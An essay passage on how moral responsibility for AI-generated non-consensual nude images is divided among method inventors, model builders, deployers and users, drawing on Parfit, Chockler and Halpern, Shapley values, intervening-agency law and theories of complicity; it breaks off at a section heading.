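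Ware applies this to technologists and concludes that they must not contribute to something wrong, even if someone else would. Williams was less strict. In his other example, Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams questions only whether it is obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams's argument also has more force against people who object to the work, as George objects to chemical weapons. Ruiz and colleagues, who taught an image generator to draw particular pets, had no such objection to their own work, so publishing it did not compromise their integrity. DeepNude's maker had at least wondered about the harm, but he sold his app anyway.

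In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because of its consequences even when it makes no difference by itself. If two people shoot a man at once and either shot would have killed him, neither shooter alone makes him worse off, but they act wrongly because together they kill him. Parfit defined the group that together causes a harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

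This definition gives odd results for inventors. Suppose Ben had published too. For any single picture, the smallest group is just the user who asked for it, so the definition excludes both inventors. For all the pictures together, the two inventors are a much smaller group than the thousands of users, so it excludes the users instead. If Ben published nothing, it is hard to say what he and Ada did together.

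Parfit soon gave up the idea. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) decided that he had been mistaken and that the effects of single acts are enough. He distinguished what people ought to do if they knew all the relevant facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe, and he based blame on the second. If each gunman fires without knowing about the other, each has attempted murder, and neither can use the other's bullet as an excuse. If each was certain that the other would fire, Parfit thinks we have to ask why they fired.

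This approach handles Hinton's excuse better than the alternatives. A rival whom an inventor knew nothing about cannot have been one of her reasons for publishing, and discovering him later doesn't change how much she is to blame, if at all. In the 1980s Hinton was working on an idea that most of his field rejected, so he could hardly have relied on someone else to do it. He has since turned to another defence, ignorance. He said in CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. A year later, Chelsea_Sun (2025) reported that he feels no guilt because he "wasn’t very aware of the risks". Whether this defence succeeds depends on what he could have foreseen.

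Knowing about a rival can change what an inventor should do. Parfit argues that one ought to hold back if doing so has no downside and there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same. But withholding a useful method does have a downside, and it achieves very little if Ada is sure that Ben will publish next month. She may do better to publish first and include a warning and a detector. If she publishes for that reason, she does nothing wrong and deserves no blame. If she publishes without considering the risks, she is just as careless as she would be if Ben did not exist.

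Replaceability lowers blame only when it was part of a decent reason for acting. It is the weakest excuse when the product has hardly any use except to wrong people. MacAskill argues that an engineer may work for an oil company if a replacement would cause just as much pollution, but he refuses to defend careers as a hit man or a child trafficker, however many others would take the job. DeepNude's maker did something less serious, but his excuse that someone else would have released such a tool within a year fails for a similar reason. He was selling a tool for digitally undressing women without their consent, and a competitor who did so a year later would have been doing the same wrong.

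## Can shares of responsibility be calculated?

An inventor whom others could have replaced is still one of the causes of what people do with the method, as are the model builder, the deployer and the user. A natural way to divide the blame among them is by how much each contributed. The philosopher Sara Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, calls this principle Proportionality. It holds that, other things being equal, people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to what they actually contributed to causing it.

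The principle that a larger contribution brings more responsibility works well when harm comes in measurable amounts. If one company puts 80% of the waste into a river and another puts in 20%, the first is more responsible. But a fake nude can't be divided into a part that the app's maker caused and a part that the inventor of diffusion models caused, so applying the principle to it requires some other way to measure their contributions.

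### Two assassins

Bernstein tests the principle on two cases. In one, two assassins who do not know about each other shoot the same victim, and either bullet would have killed him. In the other, the victim is unusually hardy and it takes both bullets to kill him. The assassins do the same thing, with the same intention, in both cases. Does each of them contribute more to the death when one bullet is enough, or when it takes two?

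If causing something means producing it, each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough, because each then does everything needed to kill the victim. The hardy victim dies only from both bullets, so each assassin does only part of what is needed. If causing something means that the result depends on you, each assassin contributes more to the hardy victim's death, because the hardy victim would have lived if either had held fire, while the ordinary victim would still have died. Bernstein supports this second answer with a case in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children, and one soldier saves the children by refusing.

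One could also say that there is no moral difference, because the assassins behaved identically. Bernstein thinks this disconnects responsibility from what actually happened. She does not choose between the other two answers, because she sees no principled rule for deciding which idea of causation to use. Both answers also have the drawback that the assassins' share of responsibility depends partly on luck, since they had no control over how hardy their victim was.

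Both structures occur in the making of a fake nude. The user's request and the deployer's app are like the bullets that hit the hardy victim, since neither works without the other. Interchangeable models are like the bullets that hit the ordinary victim. A builder whose rivals' models would have worked equally well has therefore contributed more or less than a builder with no rivals, depending on which idea of causation one prefers.

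Measuring a physical quantity such as energy does not help to calculate shares of responsibility. In another of Bernstein's examples, a scientist lifts a weapon onto a launch pad for testing, and a politician breaks into the control system and presses the button. The scientist transferred far more energy to the weapon, but the politician seems more responsible for the launch. Similarly, training an image generator takes far more electricity than typing a request, but that is not a reason to consider the builder guiltier than the man who typed the request.

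### Counting the changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a measure of responsibility and illustrate it with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, each voter still helped, but five others would have to switch sides before that voter's vote became decisive.

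Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. A voter scores 1 in the 6–5 election, where *k* is 0, and 1/6 in the 11–0 election.

Each assassin of the hardy victim scores 1, and each assassin of the ordinary victim scores 1/2. So the measure gives a definite answer to Bernstein's puzzle, but only because its definition already treats causation as dependence. Someone who thinks of causation as production has no reason to accept the measure.

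Suppose a man asks an app for a fake nude of a classmate. The app sends his request to three models, each from a different builder, and any one of the results would satisfy him. All three models rely on the same published method. The harm therefore requires the user, the deployer, the inventor and at least one of the three builders.

There would be no picture if any one of the user, the deployer and the inventor were missing, so each of them scores 1. The picture would depend on a particular builder only if the other two builders' models were missing, so each builder scores 1/3. The scores add up to 4 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a whole.

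### Dividing a fixed total

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, does produce shares. Imagine that the parties join one at a time in a random order, and that whoever completes the set required for the harm gets all the credit for it. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula, party *i*'s share is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

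Here *n* is the number of parties, *S* is any group that leaves out *i*, and *s* is its size. The term *v*(*S*) is the outcome when only the members of *S* take part, which in this example is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if not. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.

A builder completes the set only if the user, the deployer and the inventor have all joined before it and the other two builders join after it. The first three can join in six orders and the other two builders in two, so this happens in 12 of the 720 possible orders. Each builder's share is therefore 12/720, or 1/60. The three builders together get 3/60, and the remaining 57/60 goes to the user, the deployer and the inventor. Their positions are identical, so they get 19/60 each, or about 32%.

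Computer scientists use the Shapley value to work out which member of a group of software agents brought about a result. *MACIE* (2025), which describes one such tool, lists the Shapley value's attractive properties. For example, the shares add up to the whole effect, and agents in identical positions get identical shares. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent's share never falls when its influence grows.

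These properties are sensible, but the result is hard to accept. Someone who published a general technique years earlier gets exactly the same share as the man who chose the photograph and asked for the picture. Chockler and Halpern's measure also ranks the two equally. Both calculations depend only on whose contributions the harm required, and it required the method as much as the request. Neither includes what anyone wanted, knew or could control.

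### How the answer depends on the model

The shares also change with the list of parties. The table gives Shapley values for the same picture under four descriptions of the chain.

| Parties in the calculation | User and deployer, each | Each inventor | Each builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inventor, one builder | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One inventor, three interchangeable builders | 31.7% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
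| The same, plus whoever took the original photograph | 24.3% | 24.3% | 1.0% |
| Two inventors who both published, three interchangeable builders | 39.0% | 7.4% | 2.4% |

When two competitors train similar models, a builder's share falls from a quarter to less than a fiftieth, and the inventor's share rises although the inventor has done nothing new. Including the photographer lowers the user's share to 24.3%, the same as the photographer's. If a second inventor independently publishes the same method, the first inventor's share falls by about three-quarters.

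*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes that a value of this kind measures each party only against the others in the same model, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their degrees to be comparable across models. So "32% responsible" can't be interpreted without the list of parties. Even with a fixed list, the numbers depend on the formula. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, counts groups of parties rather than the orders in which they can be arranged. In the example with three builders, it gives each builder 1/24, two and a half times its Shapley value.

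Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, too, depend on how a case is modeled and which alternatives are allowed. In their example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's aim is perfect and his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In a simple model that leaves out whose rock hit first, both children are causes, with a score of 1/2 each. In a better model, Suzy is the only cause, with a score of 1. But that score depends on imagining a case in which Suzy does not throw and Billy misses despite his perfect aim. If we rule out that case as unreasonable, Suzy's score goes back to 1/2.

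The Tennessee plaintiffs have sued two model builders, xAI and Stability AI, whose scores would depend on similar details. If the app needed both companies' models to make a picture, each company scores 1. If it sent requests to both and either result was enough, each scores 1/2. If it used one model and kept the other in reserve, the reserve model's builder scores 0 and the other company, like Suzy, scores 1 or 1/2. It would be odd if a company's moral responsibility for training a model with weak safeguards varied this much with how a stranger wrote an app.

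In some cases there may be no correct description. *Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability* argues that the developer's choice of training data, the user's prompt and the platform's recommendations act at the same time and interact, rather than occurring in sequence like the events in a road accident. Whether the platform belongs in the calculation depends on which harm is being assessed, because the picture can exist without a platform that recommends it but would probably not reach a whole school.

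### Adding what each party believed

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, taking account of what people believed when they acted. An agent's degree of blame is the average of its degrees of responsibility in the situations it considered possible beforehand, weighted by the probability it gave each one. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. But if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, they all have a degree of blame of 1/10.

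This measure can separate the inventor from the deployer. The outcome has to be fairly general, such as somebody using an app of this kind to make a fake nude, because even the deployer would have given a tiny probability to a picture of this particular girl. The following probabilities are invented:

- The user knows what he is asking for, so his degree of blame is 1.
- The deployer thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will use the app this way. Its degree of responsibility would then be 1, so its degree of blame is 0.9.
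- A builder thinks there is a 30% chance that its model will end up in such an app. If that happens, the builder thinks it equally likely that the app will depend on its model alone or will have three interchangeable ones. Its degree of blame is 0.3 × (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓), or 0.2.
- The inventor, publishing years earlier, thinks there is a 2% chance that the method will lead to such an app. The inventor's degree of blame is 0.02.

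The inventor and the deployer have the same degree of responsibility, but the deployer's degree of blame is 45 times as high. The blame result is much closer to what most people would say, and the difference is due entirely to the parties' beliefs.

It also means that a deployer who never thought about misuse would have a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing about its well-documented danger to people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if calculated from the beliefs the doctor had, but high if calculated from the beliefs the doctor should have had. The formula works with either set of beliefs, but it can't determine what someone should have believed, which is most of the difficulty in assessing inventors' blame.

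The maker of an ordinary photo editor with a hundred million users is a harder case. It can be practically certain that someone will use the editor to make a fake nude, so its degree of blame is close to 1, higher than that of the undressing app's maker in the example. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left intentions and the agent's alternatives out of their account, and that moral judgement requires both. President Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima, but deciding whether he acted wrongly means asking what else he could have done. Unlike DeepNude's maker, the photo editor's maker can point to millions of harmless uses that would disappear if it withdrew the product.

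### Does causation come in degrees?

The difficulty might lie in the particular formulas, but some philosophers think any formula would face it, because there are no amounts of causation to measure.

Alex Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, takes a middle position. On his view, causes bring about an effect together and none causes it "more" than another, but some can contribute more to the causing than others. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, compare this to writing a book. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman co-authored *Good Omens*, and neither authored it more than the other, though one of them may have supplied most of the ideas.

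Beebee and Kaiserman measure each cause's contribution by how close it came to being enough by itself. For each cause, they divide the probability of the effect given that cause and the background circumstances by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes. Suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If the chance of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or 82%, and the rain 18%.

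Unlike the counting measures, this one can give a user and an inventor different shares even if we don't know what either believed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chain has only one builder, and that undressing apps are so common that the man, wanting a picture of this classmate, has a 30% chance of getting one somehow. Given only the app, the model or the method, the chance of this picture is 0.1% in each case. The man's contribution is then 99% and the inventor's is about 0.3%.

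But if such apps were rare, the man's wish might have led to a picture only 0.3% of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, his contribution falls to a half and the inventor's rises to a sixth, although neither has acted differently. Beebee and Kaiserman acknowledge this sensitivity. They write that in war, driving munitions to the front may be a large contribution in some circumstances and a small one in others, so the measure cannot provide a neat moral line between soldiers and civilians. For the same reason, it cannot provide one between users and inventors. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, nevertheless defends a use for such degrees in law, arguing that wrongdoers should pay only for the degree to which their wrongdoing contributed to a loss.

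The legal philosopher Michael Moore proposes instead that causation weakens with each event it passes through, a view Beebee and Kaiserman also discuss. This would reliably give the inventor of an early method a smaller share of responsibility than the user. But the number of events depends on how finely one divides the story. Counting every software update would produce a far longer chain than counting only new products.

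Carolina Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a measure. She imagines a dish of black beans flavoured with a little cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any other kind would do, whereas no other herb could replace the cilantro. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to say which contributed more overall, and concludes that causation only appears to come in degrees. In the example with three builders, each model is like the black beans and the method is like the cilantro.

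Defenders of closeness to sufficiency reply that one of Sartorio's two standards is better suited to judging responsibility. If it takes ten units of poison to kill the fish in a river, and one company dumps nine units and another dumps one, both contributions are necessary, but the first company still seems more responsible. And if a company dumps enough to kill the fish by itself, it should not become less responsible because a second company independently does the same. Closeness to necessity and the two counting measures give the wrong answer in both cases, which is why the inventor ranked equal to the user under the counting measures and builders scored lower for having competitors.

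On this view, each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough. Defenders say the opposite answer is appealing because either of the hardy victim's killers could have prevented the death by not shooting, and people deserve extra blame for failing to prevent a death when they could have. This seems to me the most promising treatment of Bernstein's puzzle, because it separates two things that a single number combines: how much someone contributed and whether they could have prevented the outcome. A deployer that could have refused the man's request could have prevented the picture, but one of three interchangeable builders could not, however much its model contributed.

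Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, objects to Sartorio's inference itself. Utilitarian and Kantian principles sometimes disagree about which action is right, yet hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. Denying that causation comes in degrees would also undermine questions that historians and doctors ask, such as whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, or which treatment did more to cure a patient. Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, also argues that Sartorio has not done enough to show that the appearance is illusory.

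But Demirtas's defence of degrees of causation does not establish Proportionality, the claim that responsibility is proportionate to those degrees. Suppose ten teenagers push a boulder off a trapped climber. It takes all ten, each pushing as hard as they can, but one is stronger than the rest. Perhaps the strongest contributed more to the rescue, but it is far from obvious that this teenager deserves more praise. Demirtas points out that one can accept degrees of causation and still reject Proportionality.

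In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that degrees of causation are unnecessary. Beebee had earlier set out Kaiserman's measure with him. Every measure rests on some other feature that comes in degrees, such as probability or closeness to necessity. If that feature explains why one person is more responsible than another, they argue, we can appeal to it directly. Where no such feature settles the matter, we can look at others, such as how negligent each person was.

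They use their own paper as an example. Suppose one author had the guiding idea but did little work, another put in most of the hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. These facts matter for different questions, such as whom to thank and who should do the revisions, and a single ranking would only obscure them. Similarly, in the case of fake nudes, it is useful to know that the inventor's method was indispensable, that the builder could have filtered the training data and that the deployer could have refused the request, but combining these facts into one percentage adds nothing to them.

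Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that a measure can be useful without being the only correct one. They cite experiments in which people judged businesses that had dumped waste. People considered each business less of a cause when more businesses were involved, but they were no less confident in their judgements, so the lower ratings did not just reflect doubt. In other experiments, people rated how much each member of a team had contributed to its result, and a model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings closely. These results are good evidence that people think of causation in degrees, but not that they are right to do so.

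Illari and colleagues' other argument is practical. Someone with diabetes whose blood sugar drops needs to know which of many causes mattered most to prevent another drop, and can find this out without a perfect measure. A legislator deciding whether to act first against apps, models or hosting sites is in a similar position. But Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. A legislator might have good reason to start with the hosting sites even if the users deserve most of the blame.

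## Does a later person's free choice relieve those who came before?

The man in Tennessee freely chose to make the pictures. None of the counting measures gives that fact special weight, but an older tradition, mostly from law, gives it nearly all the weight. On this view, the responsibility is his because he chose last and chose freely, so there is no need to divide it between him and the people behind the app.

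### The act that breaks the chain

Hart and Honoré gave this idea its standard form, holding that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the second intends to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, describes how the House of Lords endorsed the principle in Kennedy (No 2). A drug user had injected himself and died, and his supplier had not pressured him to do it. The Lords treated the injection as the start of a new chain of causes.

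The principle rests on some philosophers' view that what one person does by his own will cannot also be somebody else's doing. On this view, either the user or the app's maker controlled the user's request, and plainly the user did. The legal scholar Glanville Williams concluded that only the last person to choose freely, along with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that Hart and Honoré thought courts rely on a distinction people ordinarily draw, not one lawyers invented, between the causes of an event and the other things it needed in order to happen.

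The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a moral version. In an example from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Abrams refuses. Gewirth holds the terrorists, not Abrams, responsible for the deaths, because the city blows up only if they act.

The man in Tennessee fits the formula well, so the principle relieves everyone who came before him of responsibility. That seems right for Ho and colleagues, who improved a general method of generating images. But it also relieves the maker of an undressing app, whose customers choose just as freely. The principle is incomplete because it gives no way to distinguish these two cases.

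It also fits online services badly. When a deployer runs the model on its own server, the user chooses to request a picture after the deployer has launched the app, but the deployer's software acts after that choice. The deployer could have set the software to refuse the request.

### Why the break is doubtful

Courts do not apply the principle consistently. *Novus Actus and Beyond* gives the example of a police officer who fires at a suspect and kills the person the suspect is using as a human shield. The officer acts freely enough to be liable for negligence, yet the suspect remains criminally responsible for the death. A later person's free choice therefore does not always relieve the person who created the situation.

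The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought one person could cause another's voluntary act. He proposed that the more predictable a human reaction is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal chain. He also considered how much pressure the earlier person had to apply. If the slightest stimulus was enough, the second person's own character explains most of what happened, but if it took enormous pressure, the act is partly attributable to the earlier person.

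The article tests this with the case of a woman who poured acid over her former lover to disfigure him. He endured months of pain hoping to improve, and when doctors ruled that out, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal. His decision was informed and carefully considered, but the article argues that the death was at least as much her doing as his. The jury, however, convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent but not of murder.

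Feinberg's two considerations can conflict. A man who already wants a fake nude of a classmate needs little encouragement, which makes the act more his own, but also means that anyone who offers him the tool can expect him to use it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* resolves the conflict by looking at the earlier person's purpose. Someone who consciously exploits another person's inclinations is not excused because that person was easily prompted to act. In another of its cases, a man who stood to inherit plied his victim with whisky in the hope that it would kill him, and it did. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction even though the victim knew he was drinking whisky. Likewise, a firm that makes its money from men's known wish to see particular women undressed cannot excuse itself by saying that the men needed no persuading.

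In a 1985 paper, Michael Zimmerman went further and denied that intervening agents are special. He suggested that other people's choices often reduce the responsibility of those who acted earlier because such choices are often hard to foresee and control. If so, a later choice excuses those people less when it is easy to foresee or prevent.

Two examples in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) support Zimmerman. In one, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property. In the other, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake when gales are expected, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. Although the vandal, unlike the wind, has free will, it is hard to see why the worker should be less at fault for leaving the keys than for forgetting the brake. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward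 2017) makes the same comparison for deliberate harm. Someone who wants an enemy dead may ask a friend who is 60% likely to do the killing, or build a machine that works 60% of the time. If the enemy dies, the plotter is liable on the same basis either way.

*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) describes a case in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing that this gives an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar freely does so. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired a gun with the same 80% chance of success, and that Omar may be fully to blame as well.

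Many philosophers would say that Stringer is responsible only for what he told Omar, or for the death but not for the act of killing. On either description, the argument depends on Stringer's intention. Blomberg thinks that people who bring about another's wrong through recklessness or negligence can be to blame for it, but not fully. If method inventors and general model builders are to blame at all, they will usually be to blame in this lesser way.

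Later choices still matter somewhat, because each choice that a harm depends on usually makes the harm less likely. Someone early in the chain has therefore usually taken a smaller risk. If a paper raises the chance that somebody will build an undressing app by 10 percentage points, and such an app has a 50% chance of harming a given woman, the paper has raised her risk by 5 percentage points. But Bazargan-Forward shows that the earlier act can be riskier when it enables several people. A deployer with 100,000 customers is far more likely to contribute to some fake nude than any one customer is to make one.

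Bazargan-Forward also finds a difference that does not depend on risk. The vandal uses the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects, and so makes him answerable for damage he never wanted. This wrongs the worker as well as the property owner, whereas the worker does not wrong the vandal. Someone who uses a general method to make fake nudes may similarly wrong its inventors, if the misuse makes them answerable for anything. The seller of an undressing app is not wronged in this way, because customers are using the app as intended.

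### What people say about such chains

The legal scholar Sanford Kadish accepted that people assign blame differently when harm comes about through another person's choice, but he found it "a bit mysterious" where this "ingrained view" comes from. Psychologists have tested whether the view is ingrained.

In 1981 Frank Fincham and Thomas Shultz tested Hart and Honoré's theory by giving people accounts in which something intervened between one person's act and a harm. People held the first person less responsible when the intervention was a voluntary act. In 2008 David Lagnado and Shelley Channon asked people to rate how much each event in a chain had caused a bad outcome and how much blame it deserved. People gave higher ratings to intentional acts than to unintentional acts or physical events, and to later events than to earlier ones. In a second experiment, ratings were higher when the outcome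 was easier to foresee.

These findings support Hart and Honoré's claim that the law follows ordinary thinking, since ordinary thinking does seem to favour the last voluntary act. But the first person's rating was lower, not zero, so the experiments fit Feinberg's sliding scale at least as well as the view that a later choice relieves the first person entirely. The effect of foreseeability suggests that people also consider what Zimmerman thought mattered.

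Ratings also cannot show that the people giving them are right. People who blame a careless worker less because a vandal came along may have noticed something important, or they may simply have turned their anger on someone worse. The experiments describe one chain of events leading to one harm, while an inventor's method leads to millions of uses, good and bad, so reactions to a short story about two people may not carry over. A company choosing how to defend itself before a jury should take the results seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of what it owes the victims.

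### What keeps an earlier party responsible

Four features recur in cases where a later person's free choice does not relieve earlier contributors of responsibility.

An earlier person most clearly shares responsibility when they know of the particular wrongdoer. In another of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a man lends his car to someone he knows will use it in an illegal street race, and the borrower hits a pedestrian. The lender shares responsibility in a way that a car factory does not. The same goes for a shopkeeper who sells a rifle to a customer he suspects of planning a murder.

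Someone who designs a tool suited mainly to wrongdoing keeps some responsibility for the wrong done with it, even without knowing the wrongdoer. The maker of DeepNude knew what strangers would do with his app because it could only produce fake nude images of women.

Inducement means giving someone a reason to act, as Stringer does, whereas a lender or seller only supplies the means. The bulldozer worker was careless because he could easily have prevented the harm by taking the keys home.

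| | Method inventor | Model builder | Distributor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the particular wrongdoer | None, since anyone can read a paper | None once the weights are public | May know who uploads a model, but not what downloaders do with it | Can see the account, the photograph and the request |
| Design suited mainly to the wrong | Very rare | Rare, except in models trained to undress people | Depends on the model, and strong for one tuned for sexual images of a real woman | Strong for a nudify service, weak for a general chatbot |
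| Inducement | None | Usually none | Some, if the site promotes such models | Strong if the service advertises undressing |
| Easy means of prevention | Little, short of not publishing | Considerable before release, little after it | Can remove the model | Can refuse the request |

The features do not all have to be present. A general chatbot is not designed mainly for abuse and may never be advertised for it, but its operator can see and refuse a request to undress a schoolgirl. The builder of an open-weights undressing model cannot block requests after release, but has made something with hardly any use except abuse.

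Easy prevention is the most debatable of the four, because harm that looks easy to prevent in one request may be hard to prevent across millions. A filter meant to block sexual images of real people will also block some harmless pictures and miss some abusive ones. Still, the difficulty of building a perfect filter does not excuse a deployer that has none.

By this reasoning, method inventors bear little responsibility. An inventor could be responsible for publishing a technique whose main use is undressing people in images, but none of the methods behind Stable Diffusion was like that.

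### Complicity as a separate route to blame

Hart and Honoré's formula has an exception for people who act in concert, and Glanville Williams's has one for accomplices. Both allow for complicity, which is responsibility for taking part in a wrong that someone else commits. Bazargan-Forward thinks ordinary causal responsibility already covers most such cases, including supplying a gun for an armed robbery in return for a quarter of the loot. Complicity is most useful where causation is in doubt.

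The philosopher Christopher Kutz built his account around such a case, the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 planes took part, with 8,000 crew. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post on his work, just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each crewman could truthfully say that he made no difference. Kutz replies that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, however little difference they make.

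This fits the strangers who traded files with the man in Tennessee. None of them was indispensable, but each took part in a shared practice of swapping sexual images of children. It arguably fits a nudify service too. The customer and the company both intend for him to get a nude picture of the woman in the photograph, and each does part of the work. The company's real aim is money, but a getaway driver who works for a fee has the same aim and still takes part in the robbery. An inventor who has never heard of the app or its customers does not participate in anything with them.

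However, requiring a shared project leaves some people out. Bazargan-Forward imagines a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees a robbery in progress and distracts a passing police car. The robbers never learn of her help, so she has no joint plan with them, but she is surely complicit.

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, summarise a broader account from their book of 2013. Complicity, for them, is a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that is causal or at least potentially so. A person who literally carries out the wrong together with others is more than complicit, and is a co-principal who bears full responsibility for it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online essay, sets out how the book grades blame:

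Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on whether people acted voluntarily, knew that they were contributing and knew that the act was wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong was. Contribution covers how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm, whether the helper could reverse it, when the helper gave it, and whether the helper made the plan or followed someone else's. Shared purpose is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but not voluntarily, so the teller has zero responsibility and therefore zero blame.

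The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Shared purpose has no unit of measurement, and the second term, as the essay gives it, leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. But the checklist clearly separates the parties in the chain.

A nudify service acts voluntarily, knows what it is selling, and could hardly be unaware that many of the women have not agreed. It designed the whole procedure, and its help is essential to making the picture and comes immediately before the picture is produced. It also shares at least the customer's aim of producing the picture. "Complicit" may be too mild a word for this. The essay's example of co-principals is a team of consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, and a company whose own server turns a girl's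 photograph into a nude is at least as closely involved.

The essay contrasts the consultants with a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm. She contributes to the later harm but may not be blameworthy at all. Inventors of image-generation methods are in much the same position. They share no purpose with the abuser, which removes the second term, and they know little about their contribution when they publish, which reduces the first. However, publication is irreversible, which counts against them.

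Inventors sometimes know how their methods could be misused, as the latent diffusion group's own warning about deepfakes shows. Lepora and Goodin deliberately set a low threshold for complicity. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, explains that they want people to recognise early that they have "a case to answer". Such people may still have a good answer. Oskar Schindler contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving Jews from the Holocaust, and on Lepora and Goodin's view he was both complicit and right. An inventor whose method mostly does good may also have a sound justification. An inventor who knowingly helped a nudify company adapt the method would need a different one, and it is hard to imagine what it could be.

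### Is the technology neutral?

People who build these tools often express the point about free choice by saying that the technology is neutral and only its users do good or harm. TechTarget's *Ethical concerns of AI call growing adoption into question* reports that Hao Li, a computer scientist who works on visual effects, said "it's not the technology that's causing the harm" while discussing deepfakes at a conference. Li had helped to recreate the actor Paul Walker, who died before a *Fast and Furious* film was finished, and his company made digital avatars. He added that such tools were not designed to make deepfakes, but that their makers still had to be careful.

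Taken literally, the remark is half true. Software cannot be blamed, because it is not a moral agent, but in the weak causal sense it is among the causes of the harm, just as the photograph is. Even if the software is blameless, the people who designed it may not be. Quinn and Colaner distinguish the claim that all technology is neutral from the claim that some of it is, and point out that the first would excuse the designer of any technology.

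The usual reply is that a tool can make one use much easier than others. DeepNude used the same underlying technique as pix2pix, but it came trained on nude photographs and packaged as an app, so a buyer needed only a picture. Someone could have produced a fake nude with pix2pix alone, but would first have had to collect training pictures and train the model. DeepNude's additions made it easier to fake nude pictures of women and did not help with pix2pix's other uses, such as generating maps or pictures of handbags, so its maker had already done wrong before any customer chose to use it.

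Li's defence relies on this difference. When he says that his tools "were not designed to create deepfakes", he implies that it would matter if they had been. What a tool makes easy also matters, whatever its designer intended. DreamBooth makes it easy to depict a particular subject, which helps someone who wants a picture of his dog in Paris as much as someone who wants a fake picture of a colleague. It does not favour sexual pictures over others, but it does make it possible to depict private people with an image generator.

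That is a reason for inventors to think about misuse. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made roughly this point at the same conference. He argued that researchers "can't just do our research with blinders on" and should not share something widely merely because it is technically possible. Asking researchers to anticipate misuse is fair only to the extent that they could have foreseen it.

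## What could each party have foreseen, and when?

Ignorance is often a good excuse. Nobody blames a host for poisoning a guest's tea if the host could not have known there was arsenic in the sugar. Alvarez and Littlejohn note in *When Ignorance is No Excuse* that philosophers hardly disagree about this, so long as the host was not at fault for not knowing. The people behind an image generator can offer the same excuse if they did not know what others would do with it. Whether the excuse holds depends on when they acted and how much detail they needed to foresee.

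### How much detail matters

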